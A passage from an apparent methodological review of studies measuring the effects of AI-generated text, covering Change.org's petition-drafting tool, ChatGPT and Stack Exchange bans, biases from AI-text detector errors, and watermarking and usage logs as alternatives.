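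| Stack Exchange | 18 communities banned AI answers by April 2023 | Communities without a ban | Questions, answers, speed of accepted answers | Check that the bans worked |

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) studied the first case in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Change.org's tool used an OpenAI model to turn a short description of a cause into a draft petition. The main analysis compares 237,020 petitions from before the tool with 42,111 from the eleven weeks in which Australia lacked it. It leaves out the six months in between, when Change.org tested the tool on an unknown share of users.

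With the tool, the median petition grew from 110 words to about 164. Its reading level rose by one and a half school grades, and petitions became more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. A placebo test that assumed an October 2022 launch found no significant effects.

Corpus and colleagues defined the treatment as having access to the tool, whether or not a writer used it. They didn't base it on detected use because detectors make mistakes and because writers choose whether to use AI, so users may differ from non-users in skill or commitment. Change.org, by contrast, decided on access country by country. Australians could still use ChatGPT, but so could everyone else, and its effect cancels out if both groups used it equally.

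They built a detector to check whether people used the tool. It combined an existing AI-text model with two signs of the tool's drafts, a length of over 100 words and an even number of text breaks. In the week of 11 December 2023, it flagged 67.9% of petitions from the three countries with the tool and 27.7% of Australian ones. It also flagged 8.8% of petitions from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, although it was 99% accurate on test petitions. If we correct for that false-positive rate and assume the detector missed nothing, the AI shares are about 65% and 21%, so the tool added roughly 44 percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because the detector was trained on the tool's drafts and probably misses more of the petitions that Australians wrote with ChatGPT.

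These numbers show how access and use relate. If access matters only to people who take it up because it is offered, then

effect of access = share of people who take it up because of access × effect of use on them.

The 2.5-point fall in the share of petitions with a comment is an average over everyone who had the tool. Dividing it by 0.44 gives a change of about −5.7 points among the petitions that were AI-written because of the tool, with a range from −14 to +3. Change.org would care about the first number when deciding whether to keep the tool, and a petition writer would care about the second.

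The design isolates one release more cleanly than any study of a chatbot, but that release was a website button that used a model already on the market. Change.org tried different prompts during the test months, and the style of petitions shifted noticeably with them. The effect attributed to a model therefore depends on the prompts a product uses with it. The design also has only one main control country, Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison. Additional estimates that drew on New Zealand and India gave similar results.

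### What bans can and can't isolate

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub around Italy's ban. In the first two working days, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely than expected to produce anything on a given day. Over a longer window, experienced ones became less likely to close reported problems. Their earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a "sizable but short-lived decline in output" and attributed the recovery to Italians getting round the block, for instance through the anonymising network Tor. The two papers therefore differ on whether output first rose or fell.

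Neither paper measured AI text, but the ban would suit a detector study well. Slow adoption or drift in human writing could not easily explain a fall in the flag rate of Italian documents in April 2023 followed by a recovery in May. This pattern would show the effect of removing all of ChatGPT's models together, since GPT-4 had been available for little more than two weeks when the ban began.

The fall might be small. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) applied a classifier for ChatGPT-modified abstracts to preprints from many countries and found more use in countries where ChatGPT is prohibited. Scientists there often need help with English, and restrictions don't remove that need. Some of the difference may come from false positives on non-native English. Either way, it is risky to assume that people in a country without official access don't use chatbots, as the Stack Overflow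 study partly did with Russia and China.

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) matched 15 Stack Exchange communities that banned generative AI with 85 others. After a ban, the number of questions rose by about 13%, but the share that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 17%. Both changes came from communities outside science and technology.

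Ma and colleagues also ran a detector on the 230,000 answers in their sample and flagged 3.6%. The flag rates of the two groups were similar before the bans and significantly lower in the banning communities afterwards. Both groups had access to the same models in the same weeks, so a new model's effect on the detector's sensitivity should largely cancel when the groups are compared. But moderators used detectors to decide which answers to remove, so the AI answers that survived are disproportionately those that detectors miss. The detector's sensitivity therefore probably fell in the banning communities, and the drop in their flag rate would then overstate how much AI text disappeared.

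The first bans came within about a week of ChatGPT's launch, which leaves little time to compare the groups beforehand. A ban on all AI answers, like the one in the ICML experiment on peer reviewers, shows the effect of a rule while the available models stay the same. It doesn't show which model people would otherwise have used.

### When detected AI use is the cause

Other researchers treat a detector's flag as the cause and ask what follows from it. Errors then do a different kind of damage. Suppose that AI use changes some outcome by τ, that a share R of flagged texts really are AI text, and that a share M of unflagged texts are too. If the errors are otherwise random, the average difference between flagged and unflagged texts is

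(R − M)·τ.

For a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, R − M is 0.49 when 1% of texts are AI text and 0.95 when 20% are. If the share rose from 1% to 20% between an early release and a later one, a researcher who compared the months after each would conclude that the effect of AI use had nearly doubled, even if τ had not changed.

Knight and Bart (2023), in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, ran the detector ZeroGPT on Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and Amazon reviews of camera products. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of Amazon reviews it flagged as AI-generated rose from about 3% to 6%. Flagged reviews on Amazon received 0.15 standard deviations fewer "helpful" votes than others, and the gap in "useful" votes on Yelp was almost the same.

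They used reviews from before the launch to test whether false positives could produce this result. On Yelp, the early flagged reviews received about as many votes as the rest. On Amazon they received more, by 0.08 standard deviations after controlling for length, star rating and similar features, so the human writing that ZeroGPT flags there tends to be unusually helpful. If half of the flags after the launch were still such mistakes, the published difference of −0.148 would equal 0.5·τ + 0.5·0.08. That puts τ at about −0.38, two and a half times the published difference.

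Another bias works in the opposite direction. AI use grew during 2023, so flagged reviews were on average newer than unflagged ones and had less time to collect votes. Knight and Bart don't list the review's date among their controls, so part of the gap in votes may come from age. They also compared Yelp reviewers with themselves before and after the launch and found a smaller negative effect. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, but Yelp shows only a first name, an initial and a town, so some "reviewers" may be several people.

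The problem is worse when studies treat a raw detector score as the cause. Khan and colleagues relate Binoculars scores to citations, but scores fell by only 0.004 after ChatGPT's launch, while the standard deviation across articles is 0.059. Almost all of the variation in scores comes from ordinary differences in how people write, which could entirely explain a link with citations. *Where there's a will there's a way* found that preprints flagged for ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views, with no significant difference in citations. It says more research is needed before interpreting this as an effect of ChatGPT.

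### Naming the model that wrote a text

If analysts could tell which model wrote each text, they could measure the new model's share directly. They would still have to estimate how much of that share replaced text by older models.

One way is to train a detector to identify the generator. The PNAS experiment suggests that this works much better for identifying a model's generation than its maker. When two models' texts are hard to tell apart, small errors in the share of labels cause large errors in the estimates. For example, if a classifier answers "model A" for 60% of A's texts and 50% of B's, J is only 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the share of "A" labels becomes an error of ten points in A's estimated share.

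For example, Corpus and colleagues trained their detector on human petitions and drafts from Change.org's tool, and it still flagged over a quarter of petitions in Australia, where nobody had the tool. Some were false alarms, and the rest were presumably written with other chatbots. The test set contained no text from those chatbots, so the 99% accuracy doesn't measure how well the detector separates their text from the tool's. *Where there's a will there's a way* acknowledges the same limit and can't rule out that authors used models other than ChatGPT.

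Watermarks would be more reliable. In a common scheme, the company uses a secret key to split the vocabulary randomly into two halves, with a new split for each word, and makes the model slightly prefer one half. A 200-word human text contains about 100 words from the preferred halves, with a standard deviation of about seven. A watermarked text with 140 such words is more than five standard deviations above that average.

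Watermarks also help to measure trends, because human writing can't drift towards a random half of the vocabulary. Human text should therefore have about 50% of its words in the preferred halves, and no control period is needed to establish this. If watermarked text has 70% and a whole corpus has 52%, then about 10% of the corpus carries the mark. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. But a watermark identifies only models whose makers add one, anyone who runs an open model can leave it out, and rewriting a text with another model removes most of it.

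Providers' usage logs come closest to a direct record. *Where there's a will there's a way* lists the lack of such data as its first limitation, and Corpus and colleagues worked from public pages, without Change.org's internal records of who had used the tool. Logs record what a model wrote but not whether anyone published it. Still, monthly figures for how much text each model writes, by type of task, would supply the weights w(m, t) needed to calculate a detector's average sensitivity.
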